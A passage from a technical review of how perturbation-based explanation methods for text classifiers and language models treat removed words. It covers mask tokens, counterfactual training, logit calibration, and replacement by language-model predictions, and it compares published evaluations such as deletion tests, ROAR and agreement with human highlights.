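Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in the training data. Suppose the classifier gives "pleasant" a 0.95 probability of being positive and the lone mask 0.50. The occlusion score for "pleasant" is the difference, 0.45. A second classifier, trained with another seed, might learn the dictionary equally well but give the mask 0.90, which would reduce the score to 0.05.

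Both scores accurately reflect how each classifier responds to the mask. But the response to a lone mask played no part in classifying "pleasant", so each score includes an arbitrary number when it is used to measure what the model relied on for its prediction.

Hase and colleagues then compared five replacement rules. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds on each of two datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from movie reviews, and SNLI tests whether a model can decide if one sentence follows from another. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Because every rule removed the same tokens, Hase and colleagues attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each replacement was to the model.

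Attention masking and mask tokens did best. The largest lead of the better of these two over the best other rule ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points less accurate than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2, and deletion was up to 4.7 points less accurate than attention masking for RoBERTa on the same dataset.

The fifth rule, averaging over words proposed by a language model, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best. This is weak evidence against realistic replacements, because with perfect proposals and a perfect classifier, that average would be the best possible guess from the remaining words. The rule may have done poorly because it is hard to fill in half or more of a sentence at once, which leave-one-out never requires.

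### Training on masked inputs

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose making the filler familiar to the model during training. In their method, Counterfactual Training, every text in a training batch appears twice with the same label, once intact and once with tokens removed at random so that only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% remain. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the occlusion rules almost disappeared.

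The training also changed how good explanations appeared to be. For each SNLI example, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that would preserve the model's confidence. The best sets raised confidence by an average of 1.5 points over the full text with ordinary BERT models, but lowered it by 15.4 points after Counterfactual Training. The ordinary models' result looked better because unfamiliar inputs made it easy to find some combination of words that pushed confidence towards 0% or 100%.

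This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only Parallel Local Search, a method Hase and colleagues designed, consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random sets of words and keeps any change that improves the metric. Because it optimizes the metric used to judge it, its success shows that better scores are possible, but not that the model relied on the chosen words.

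Madsen and colleagues extended the remedy to cover any amount of masking. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half the texts were intact and each of the others had a random 0% to 100% of its tokens masked. They then checked whether masked texts produced unusual values inside the network compared with masked texts from a validation set, a test that can reveal problems but cannot rule them out.

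A deletion test measured faithfulness by masking tokens in rounds and recalculating the scores after each round. An explanation passed if accuracy fell further than it did with random masking. In results for 16 datasets, occlusion methods became consistently more faithful after the new fine-tuning. They were also generally more faithful than gradient methods, but this comparison is less informative than it looks because the test masks tokens and an occlusion score is itself the measured effect of masking a token.

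As in the two-word example, training on masked inputs moves occlusion scores towards conditional ones, so occlusion then underrates words that the context predicts. The scores also explain the newly trained model, so they don't help someone who needs to explain a model already in use.

### Correcting the output instead

MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities:

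R(z) = Wz + b

Here z is the list of logits, W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. The correction is affine, meaning each new logit is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. To find W and b, Sridhar and colleagues remove random parts of many inputs and fit the correction so that the output for each reduced input matches the class the model predicted for the intact one. A question with four possible answers requires only 20 numbers, and the fitting problem is convex, so standard methods find the best solution. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each amount of removal.

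For language, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced 0% to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". The alternatives to MCal included dropping the tokens, fine-tuning the model on questions with about half the tokens hidden, and attention masking. Fine-tuning left a missingness bias of 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA. For scale, a model that normally chose each of four answers equally often would have a bias of 0.17 if it began choosing one of them 52% of the time.

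Sridhar and colleagues found that, across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning or architectural changes such as attention masking. Simple replacements, such as dropping tokens, gave inconsistent results. On MedQA, using a separate correction for each amount of removal worked better than using a single one, and accuracy did not fall. The separate corrections seem important to MCal's success, because a single correction typically did worse than retraining.

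The bias measure also suits MCal particularly well. MCal's correction includes offsets, so its best fit makes the average probability of each class equal to that class's share of the predictions on intact inputs, which is almost what the bias measure tests. A low bias therefore shows that the overall skew is gone, but not that the model is using the remaining words properly. If the blanks prevented the network from processing those words, the logits contain no information about them that MCal could recover.

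The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker for text than for images. On brain scans, it improved the sufficiency of both LIME and SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-value method. For text, Sridhar and colleagues show how MCal changed LIME scores for GPT-4o-mini on selected MedQA questions. In a question about cancer drugs, "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs, became more important, and the anatomical term "suprapubic" became less important. They say this result needs review by medical experts and further tests of faithfulness. The change makes the explanation more plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness.

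Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct the model's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides every logit by one number chosen on intact inputs. This can make calibration worse when parts of the input are missing. For a vision transformer shown partly blacked-out images, temperature scaling raised the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306. Their method, ReCalX, uses a different number for each range of removal rates and reduced the error to 0.008.

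They explain why calibration matters with a formula for the predictive power of a set of features S, which is how much the model's average loss (its penalty for poor predictions) falls when it sees S:

predictive power of S = baseline bias + information about the answer − calibration error

Baseline bias is how far the model's output is from the true class frequencies when every input is hidden. It is the same for every set S of visible inputs. So if two sets give the model equal information about the answer, any difference in their predictive power must come from the model being worse calibrated when given one of them.

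This formula concerns importance averaged over a whole dataset. Decker and colleagues also prove a bound for single predictions, but it is too loose to be useful. It says that, with probability 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2C + √(8 log(1/δ))

where C is the largest calibration error. At 95% probability, the square root alone is about 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them can never exceed 4, and the bound rules nothing out.

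The experiments are more persuasive. On an electricity price dataset, Decker and colleagues removed the three features with the highest Shapley values and retrained the network. Its loss rose by 33% with scores adjusted by ReCalX and by 24% with unadjusted scores. ReCalX also made explanations of image classifiers more stable under tiny changes to the input.

The ReCalX experiments used images and tables, not text. For text, the benefit would depend on how the scores are computed. ReCalX never changes which class the model predicts. In a two-class model, it also cannot change a leave-one-out ranking, because every run hides one word and therefore uses the same temperature. It could change LIME scores and Shapley values, which combine runs with different numbers of hidden words.

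### Language models trained to read masks

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used masks from the start of training for Steerling-8B, a model that generates text by masked diffusion. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in each block of text, anywhere from none to all, with mask tokens, and the model learns to restore the originals. To do this well, it must rely on the visible tokens and treat each mask as carrying no information.

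They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. "Agreement" requires that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input. "Validity" requires that training included the kind of change that defines the scores. They argue that autoregressive language models, which learn by predicting the next token, fail the validity condition because they never learn a symbol for missing text. Zero embeddings and padding tokens are out-of-distribution inputs for these models.

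Steerling-8B meets the validity condition if the score is the drop in output when a mask replaces a token, which is how Madsen and colleagues define input attribution. But they compute scores with integrated gradients, which moves a token's embedding in small steps from the mask's embedding to the word's own and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way. The model was trained only on masks and words, not on blends such as 40% mask and 60% "superb", although they describe the steps as states on which it was trained. Replacing the token with a mask in one step would be safer.

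The masks came with a new architecture and training method, so few people can apply this solution to a model they already have. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models on standard benchmarks, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This suggests that a model can learn to handle masks without losing much capability.

### Are mask tokens neutral?

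Not everyone agrees that masks are a problem for ordinary language models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 50 open language models respond to trivial changes in a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". They replaced words in the question and answer options with a mask token chosen for each model. In their view, this removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

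Much depends on whether they are right, because their method uses masks heavily. It divides a model's output into interactions, the effects that groups of words have only when they appear together. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. With v as the output when only the listed words are visible, the interaction is

I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(nothing)

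All four inputs contain masks, since even the first hides "He is a". Qin and colleagues prove that the interactions add up to the model's output for every masked version of the sentence. But this follows from the arithmetic and would hold even for a filler that badly distorted the model's output.

They also found that models with less stable interactions gave less consistent answers when the prompt changed. The consistency measure uses no masks, so the interactions seem to capture something real about prompt sensitivity. But it's still unclear whether a particular interaction comes from the words or from the mask.

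The models come from families such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo, which learn mainly by predicting the next token. The Steerling-8B paper's argument implies that a mask should be out-of-distribution for all of them. Qin and colleagues would be right about a model that had learned to handle masks in any combination of positions and kept that ability through later fine-tuning. They could also be right about some ordinary models, because a large model has probably been trained on many fill-in-the-blank exercises and might treat an unfamiliar symbol as a gap. The critics are right wherever the output for a masked text depends on the particular symbol or on the random seed.

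The default assumption for an autoregressive model should be that a mask is not neutral, but this can be tested on any given model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted how many masked texts a statistical test flagged as out-of-distribution. Passing such a test would not show that the mask is neutral, since a text containing an unknown token can be in-distribution while the token still suggests a rare word. A more direct check is to repeat the explanation with a different mask token, with attention masking and with deletion. If the ranking of the words changes substantially, as LIME's ranking of image regions did when the filler colour changed, part of each score comes from the filler.

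## Replacing words with a language model's predictions

Replacing a word with others that could plausibly stand in its place avoids the question of how a classifier treats a blank. For text, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) proposed this as input marginalization in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, and Harbecke and Alt (2020) proposed it as OLM in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. Both methods combine leave-one-out with conditional replacement, using BERT to estimate which words fit the gap. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, then tested input marginalization more widely and found no evidence that it explains a classifier better than deleting the word.

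### From candidate words to a score

Input marginalization scores one token at a time, in five steps:

1. Hide the token behind a mask and give the sentence to BERT, which returns a probability for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
2. Discard the tokens whose probability is below a threshold.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the gap and run the classifier on the completed sentence.
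4. Average the classifier's outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities.
5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original output.

Only BERT receives the mask. The classifier always gets a complete sentence. If p is its output for the original sentence, p(w) its output with candidate w in the gap, and q(w) BERT's probability for w, then

p̄ = Σ q(w) p(w) / Σ q(w)

score = log₂[ p / (1 − p) ] − log₂[ p̄ / (1 − p̄) ]

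where both sums run over the candidates that passed the threshold. In the invented example of the movie review, the output was 0.90 with "superb" and averaged 0.49 over "good", "weak" and "uneven". The log-odds fall from 3.17 to −0.06, so "superb" scores 3.23.

OLM scores a word as p − p̄, without logarithms, which gives 0.41 for "superb". It also samples 100 replacements from BERT instead of going through a list of candidates. The two scales rank words within one text in the same order, because every score starts from the same p, but they can rank words from different texts differently. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 0.09 in probability, less than "superb", but 3.46 in log-odds, more than "superb".

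Running the classifier on the whole vocabulary for every token would be very slow, so Kim and colleagues measured how many candidates they could drop without changing the scores.

| Candidates kept | Average number per token | Correlation with scores from the full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.000001 | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
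| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 1,000 most likely | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| The 100 most likely | 100 | 0.9823 |

A probability threshold works better than a fixed number of candidates because some gaps have many plausible fillers and others have only one or two. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at 0.00001, so a 20-token sentence needs about 16,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 20 for deletion. The method can also score two tokens jointly, but each pair has about 600,000 combinations, roughly the square of the number of candidates for one token.

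### What the two papers claimed

Kim and colleagues argue that blanks inflate the scores of unimportant tokens. One of their classifiers gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the output to 0.890, which gives the comma a score of 2.5 on the log-odds scale. The comma scores much lower with realistic replacements. The output was 0.977 with "a" in its place and 0.457 with "not", but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affected the average.

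Harbecke and Alt had a related concern about grammar. If a classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative, deleting any word from "It's a masterpiece" could turn the prediction negative, so every word would look important. In a negative review, deleting a word would not change the prediction, so no word would look important.

Realistic replacements can also show how strong a word is compared with its alternatives. Input marginalization gave "bit" a negative score for the class "negative" in a review that called a film a bit disappointing, because more likely words such as "very" would have made the review harsher. In *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021), a classifier was 98% sure that "good film, but very glum" was positive. BERT replaced "glum" with "bad" in 26 of 100 samples, and the classifier's output for "positive"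 fell to 0.003 each time. The score compares "glum" with what the critic might have written instead, so "glum" counted in favour of a positive review despite being a negative word.

The quantitative evidence in 2020 was thin. Kim and colleagues ran a deletion test on 700 sentences from SST-2, a movie-review dataset. To keep the altered text realistic, they replaced the highest-scored tokens with BERT's suggestions instead of removing them, and stopped after replacing 20% of the sentence. The area under the curve of the classifier's output, where lower is better, was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for occlusion with the unknown token and 0.528 for occlusion with zeros. Input marginalization therefore did best, by a small margin, but they did not compare it with deleting the token.

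They also used human sentiment tags for individual words in SST-2. Neutral words received an average score of 0.053 from input marginalization and 0.175 from occlusion with zeros. Of the words tagged positive, 72% were among the ten highest-scored tokens with input marginalization and 64% with occlusion. These comparisons measure agreement with people, so they are evidence of plausibility.

Harbecke and Alt wrote that no general test of explanation methods exists, and they only measured how far OLM's scores differed from those of other methods. The average correlation with deletion scores was 0.60 on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, 0.52 on SST-2, and 0.25 on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The choice of replacement therefore affects the scores a great deal, but low correlations cannot show which scores are right.

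On CoLA, replacing words with BERT's predictions can show why a sentence is ungrammatical but not why another is grammatical, because BERT tends to repair broken sentences. When BERT changed "The person confessed responsible" to "The person was responsible", the classifier's prediction flipped and "confessed" scored highly. BERT's replacements in "This teacher is a genius" were also grammatical, so nothing comparable happened. Harbecke compared 165 ungrammatical and 678 grammatical sentences that the classifier had judged correctly and confidently. The average word scored 0.275 in the ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in the grammatical ones. Deleting words or replacing them with the unknown token had the opposite bias, because both make grammatical sentences ungrammatical.

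The scores therefore depend on the language model as well as the classifier. Kim and colleagues showed this by training BERT further on movie reviews, which made it better at predicting that a review would mention a film. Although the classifier had not changed, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They considered the new scores more reasonable, since neither word expresses an opinion.

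### Each method wins its own deletion test

Pham and colleagues reproduced Kim and colleagues' result and added the missing comparison, leave-one-out with plain deletion. They ran two versions of the deletion test on BERT classifiers, one that deletes the highest-scored tokens and one that replaces them with BERT's most likely suggestion. Besides SST-2, they used e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI sentence pairs in which people have highlighted the important words. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better.

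| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out, deletion | Leave-one-out, zeros | Leave-one-out, unknown token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.437 | 0.446 |
| SST-2, test uses BERT's words | 0.492 | 0.507 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 | 0.280 | 0.374 |
| e-SNLI, test uses BERT's words | 0.282 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.364 |

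Input marginalization ranked first in every test that replaced words with BERT's predictions, but last in both tests that deleted words, where leave-one-out with deletion ranked first. The same two methods ranked first on SST-2 when RoBERTa proposed the replacement words instead of BERT.

This outcome is nearly guaranteed. Leave-one-out gives its highest score to the word whose deletion lowers the output most, which is by definition the best word to remove first in a deletion test. Kim and colleagues' deletion test is therefore not independent evidence for input marginalization. By the same reasoning, the lower figures for deletion in the other test are not evidence that deletion is more faithful.

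Pham and colleagues also used a shortcut for input marginalization, averaging over only the ten most likely candidates, which together hold 81% of BERT's probability on SST-2. The shortcut's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of the original version, so individual explanations could differ noticeably. Results on the deletion tests hardly changed. The shortcut scored 0.473 and the original 0.478 when the test deleted words, and 0.492 and 0.482 when it used BERT's words instead. Their remaining tests used only the shortcut.

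### Retraining, human highlights and random weights

ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, does not favour either method so directly. Pham and colleagues scored the tokens in every SST-2 example, deleted the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30%, and trained five new classifiers on what remained. They then repeated the test, replacing those tokens with BERT's predictions instead of deleting them. A better explanation should make the new classifiers less accurate.

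In the ROAR test with 10% of the tokens deleted, accuracy was 74.6% for leave-one-out with deletion, 76.2% for input marginalization and 89.2% when the tokens were chosen at random, so both methods find words that matter. At 30%, the order reversed, with 67.9% for leave-one-out and 66.5% for input marginalization. When BERT's words replaced the removed tokens, the two methods were never more than 0.6 points apart. Only the difference at 10% with deletion was statistically significant (p = 0.037), and one such result in six comparisons is weak evidence that the methods differ, so they tie on this test.

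Leave-one-out with deletion agreed better than input marginalization with the words that people had highlighted. Pham and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had highlighted with the share of highlighted words that the method selected. On SST the difference was small, 0.534 against 0.519. On e-SNLI, where they counted only words that at least three annotators had highlighted, the scores were 0.521 and 0.457. The gap was largest on MultiRC, which asks questions about paragraphs and has about 300 tokens per example, with scores of 0.232 and 0.093. Input marginalization selected only 6% of the tokens there, while people had highlighted 16%.

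These results concern plausibility, not faithfulness. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the two are correlated in three larger language models. For about 400 e-SNLI examples per model, they measured how closely each explanation matched human highlights and how well its top words preserved the model's prediction. The absolute correlation between these measures was below 0.04 for every model. A correlation of 0.14 would usually be detectable in samples this large, so any real correlation is probably weak.

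The weight-randomization test is more relevant because it shows whether the scores change when the classifier does. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random ones and recomputed the scores. On SST-2, the score changed sign for 71% of tokens with leave-one-out and 62% with input marginalization. On e-SNLI, the figures were 56% and 50%. The average change in the size of a score was also about 1.5 times as large for leave-one-out.

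Input marginalization thus depends less on the classifier, as expected, since its scores also depend on BERT's predictions. The difference is moderate, though, and most of its scores still changed sign. The comparison of sizes is also less informative on SST, where leave-one-out's scores started out larger.

### Predictable words such as "stepping"

Pham and colleagues' main objection, which does not depend on any of these tests, is that words score close to zero when BERT can easily predict them from the rest of the sentence. One positive review calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. Given the other words, BERT assigns "stepping" a probability of 0.979 and "stone" 0.976. The original word is one of the candidates, so nearly all of the average comes from the unchanged sentence and both words score close to zero. They still did when Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier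 three times. The same happened with "hot", "air" and "balloons" in a sentence about hot air balloons, where any two of the words make the third easy to predict.

This is the tendency of conditional replacement to underrate predictable parts, and its size is easy to work out. Let q be BERT's probability for the original word and r the classifier's average output for all other candidates. Then

p − p̄ = (1 − q)(p − r)

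so the difference in probability can never exceed 1 − q. For "stepping" that is 0.021, however much the classifier relies on the word. In the invented review, if BERT had given "superb" itself a probability of 60%, OLM's score would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.16 without any change in the classifier.

Predictable words are common, even among those that people highlighted as most important. BERT's first choice was the original token 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. When it was right, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86, from which Pham and colleagues derived a ceiling of about 0.19 on the scores of such words. Among the highlighted words, BERT recovered fewer in the short texts of SST (41%) and e-SNLI (43%), but slightly more in MultiRC (69%).

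The ceiling applies to OLM but not to input marginalization's log-odds. If a classifier is 99.9% sure of its prediction and every alternative to "stepping" would reduce its output to zero, its average output is still 0.978, yet the log-odds fall by 4.5. Pham and colleagues' claim that the design always forces such scores to near zero is therefore too strong. But the words in a text rank in the same order on both scales, so predictable words still tend to rank low.

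Harbecke defends the low scores, arguing that OLM is meant to measure the information a word gives the classifier, and that a word the language model can predict with near certainty adds almost none. This aim is coherent, but it differs from finding out which words the classifier used. A classifier may depend entirely on "hot", and BERT's ability to guess the word from "air balloons" is not evidence for or against that. Pham and colleagues have the better argument about faithfulness.

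One possible fix is to leave the original word out of the average. Pham and colleagues reject this because the remaining candidates are so improbable that the sentence would again be out of distribution. Their objection seems too strict for "stepping", because the next candidate, "rolling", has a probability of only 0.005 but "rolling stone" is ordinary English. The fix would work less well for "hot", whose most likely alternative, "compressed", has a probability of 0.0001.

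A better language model would not solve the problem. It would estimate the conditional average more accurately, but it would also predict more of the original words, as BERT did with "film" after training on movie reviews.

### Removing one word or half the sentence

Replacing words with realistic ones can only help if unrealistic input was causing harm. Pham and colleagues gauged this harm by measuring how far accuracy fell when they altered the text.

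| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 points | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 points | 25.7 points | 17.9 points |

Deleting one token lowered accuracy only slightly, and accuracy was at most 1.3 points higher when a language model's prediction replaced the token instead. Accuracy fell far more with LIME, which removes half of the tokens on average and leaves fragments. Pham and colleagues conclude that realistic replacements are largely unnecessary for leave-one-out.

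Accuracy is a coarse measure for this purpose because it changes only when the predicted class changes. In Kim and colleagues' example, the prediction stayed positive when a padding token replaced the comma, but the comma still received a sizeable score. Single deletions could distort many scores in this way without affecting accuracy. Still, leave-one-out did as well as input marginalization under ROAR, which suggests that any such distortion was too small to spoil leave-one-out's ranking of the top words.

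LIME benefits more from this change. Pham and colleagues modified it so that BERT fills each gap with its most likely token, and kept the rest of the method, including the 1,000 altered copies of each text. Under ROAR on SST-2, they tried three ways of treating the top-scored words: deleting them, replacing them with BERT's words, and replacing them with words from a BERT model trained further on movie reviews. In all nine comparisons, the retrained classifiers were less accurate with the new version of LIME than with the original, by 0.1 to 6.6 points.

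The largest of these gains calls for some caution. When ordinary LIME chose the words to delete, the retrained classifiers were more accurate with 30% of the tokens missing (77.5%) than with 20% (75.3%). Deleting more words should not raise accuracy, so the pattern of deletions may itself have revealed the label. When BERT's predictions filled the gaps instead, accuracy fell steadily, as expected, and the improved LIME led by 4.0, 3.0 and 0.1 points.

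The improvement also only brought LIME level with the simpler method, leave-one-out with deletion. In the six comparisons that Pham and colleagues ran for both, each did better in three. Realistic text did not make LIME's explanations seem more sensible to people either. On SST, F1 with the human highlights was 0.557 with BERT's words and 0.568 without them. Training BERT further on movie reviews did not change this.

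For LIME, Pham and colleagues compared BERT's replacement words only with deletion. Mask tokens might have been a stronger baseline, since they preserved accuracy much better than a language model's predictions when Hase and colleagues removed a large share of the text.

### Larger models and newer text generators

All the classifiers in *Double Trouble* were versions of BERT, which is small by current standards. Basu and Chakraborty found that the choice of replacement still affects how explanations are judged for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation scored highest, removed or replaced the rest, and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random 20%. The replacements came from other examples in the dataset, so this is a form of marginal replacement. For example, "A gorgeous witty seductive movie"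 could become "gorgeous a seductive an".

In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, scores taken from the model's attention beat the random selection 86.4% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% when they were replaced. Gradient scores barely changed, at 83.7% and 83.4%. The attention scores therefore looked better than the gradient scores under deletion but worse than chance under replacement. Among the 28 combinations of model and dataset for attention scores, switching between deletion and replacement moved five across the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. For short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points.

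This supports Pham and colleagues' finding that a test's result can reverse when the test removes words differently. Basu and Chakraborty tested neither input marginalization nor leave-one-out, so their results do not show whether Pham and colleagues' comparison of the two holds for larger models.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replace BERT with a large language model. They hide some of the words in a text and ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps without changing any other word. They ask it to keep the classifier's label in half of the 20 versions of each text and to change the label in the other half. LIME then fits its linear model as usual.

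The LIME-LLM results seem to contradict those of Pham and colleagues on human highlights. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a highlighted word outranks one that is not highlighted, so 0.5 is chance. On SST-2, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 and ordinary LIME scored 0.510. Their respective scores were 0.627 and 0.336 on HateXplain, a dataset of toxic posts, and 0.598 and 0.255 on CoLA.

Ordinary LIME is a strange baseline here, because a value of 0.255 means that it systematically ranked the highlighted words near the bottom. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. On HateXplain, reversing it would have given 0.664. Something other than broken text, such as scores with the wrong sign, may explain part of the gap. The test set was also small, with 50 examples from each dataset.

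Claude can identify words that express an opinion without using the classifier. The method also gives Claude the target label and preferentially hides words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words. The scores' agreement with people may therefore reflect Claude as well as the BERT classifier they are supposed to explain. When Mihaila and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-4.1 and kept the same classifier, the result on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578. They did not test faithfulness by altering the classifier's input or by retraining.

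Explanations appear to get worse when the generator has more freedom. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) also combines LIME with a large language model, which rewrites whole sentences. A paraphrase can change vocabulary, tone and grammar at once, so the linear model cannot separate their effects on the prediction. In Mihaila and colleagues' experiments, LLiMe scored 0.439 on SST-2. It also produced no valid explanation for 86% of the toxic posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

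*Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Zimek and colleagues, 2024) argues against using neural generators at all, because they make one opaque model part of the explanation of another. Its method, XPROB, edits texts using explicit probabilities based on the words around each gap. On two datasets, XPROB performed about as well as methods that use neural generators, and its explanations were more stable.

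## Explaining generated text with replaced prompts and alternative answers

A classifier returns one probability for each class, so its outputs for two inputs are easy to compare. A language model usually samples one token at a time from the probabilities it computes, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different answers. If the answer changes when the prompt is altered, the change may be due to sampling alone. Most methods therefore keep the model's original answer and measure how likely it is under the altered prompt.

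### Scoring a fixed response

Let x be the original prompt, x′ the altered prompt and y the response, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The score of the alteration is

score = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′)

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A program feeds the model the altered prompt followed by the original response and records the probability of each response token, without generating new text. Suppose a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 under the original prompt and 0.2 and 0.9 under the altered one. The probability of the response falls from 0.72 to 0.18, so the score is log 4, or 1.39 in natural-log units (nats), all of it from the first token.

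Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use fixed responses to find which parts of a context led a model to make a statement. To explain one sentence of a long answer, they score only that sentence and leave the earlier part of the answer in place. Finding what led to a statement is different from finding a source that supports it. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, there may be no passage that supports the claim, but removing the misread one should make the claim less likely.

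Keeping the earlier part of the answer can hide the prompt's influence on the rest. Suppose a model reads a passage about a space probe, writes "The passage gives the launch year as 1997" and then answers "1997". Removing the passage will hardly change the probability of the final "1997", because the model can copy it from its own previous sentence. Scoring the reasoning and the answer together avoids this problem.

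*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer again instead of scoring a fixed response. The method removes one piece of information, such as a user's suggested answer, and generates four new answers. If the model originally gave the suggested answer, the suggestion counts as influential when at most one new answer agrees with it, and as non-influential when at least three do. A suggestion that raises an answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.99 would usually count as non-influential, although its fixed-response score is positive (0.21). Answering again shows whether the information changed what the model would say, while a fixed-response score also reflects information that only made the model more certain.

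### Replacing prompt tokens with plausible alternatives

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, apply realistic replacement to prompts. Their method explains one output token at a time:

1. Give every prompt token a random starting score.
2. Pick 30% of the prompt tokens at random and replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts.
3. Measure Δp, the fall in the probability of the output token.
4. Add log[(1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)] to the running score of each replaced token, and subtract the same amount from every other token.
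5. Repeat until the model can do without the low-scored tokens. The test is to replace the lowest-scored 70% and check that the output token is still among the model's three most likely choices.

If a replacement lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, ReAGent adds 0.85 to the score of each replaced token and subtracts 0.85 from the score of every other token. An important token's score rises whenever the token is replaced, while an unimportant token's gains and losses tend to cancel out. ReAGent finally converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so it cannot show that a token made the output less likely.

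In one example, GPT-2 predicted "Nashville" from a prompt about a traveller who arrived in Tennessee and was staying in "my favorite city". ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city". Integrated gradients also highlighted "Tennessee" but assigned importance to an irrelevant sentence about a phone call.

Zhao and Shan compared their method with seven others based on gradients, attention or LIME, but not with leave-one-out occlusion. They used six models from the GPT and OPT families, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They evaluated each explanation by setting parts of the token vectors to zero, mostly for tokens it scored highly, and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The reported scores are logarithms of the ratio between a method's result and that of a random explanation, so zero means no better than chance.

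| Task | ReAGent | LIME | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a related word, such as "Nashville" | 5.40 | 0.41 | 1.87 |
| Answering "why" questions about a story | 4.50 | 0.25 | 2.16 |
| Continuing a biography | 1.98 | 1.91 | 1.38 |

The test doesn't use ReAGent's own replacement rule, so the result is less circular than the deletion tests of input marginalization. But it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, because each score sets the chance that the test zeroes part of a token. Some results also reverse the average ranking. On biographies, LIME scored 3.58 and 5.79 for the two GPT-2 models, while ReAGent scored 1.11 and 2.93.

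Realistic words may not be the reason for ReAGent's success. When Zhao and Shan replaced tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, scores on this test rose for all six models, for example from 5.11 to 8.17 for the larger GPT-2. On a companion test that keeps the high-scored tokens, random replacements did better for four of the six. But random replacements needed 3,126 to 4,878 rounds on average, compared with 108 to 364 for RoBERTa's words, and the extra rounds may have improved the scores. RoBERTa's words clearly made the method faster, but there is no sign that they made it more faithful.

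### Using the model's own predictions

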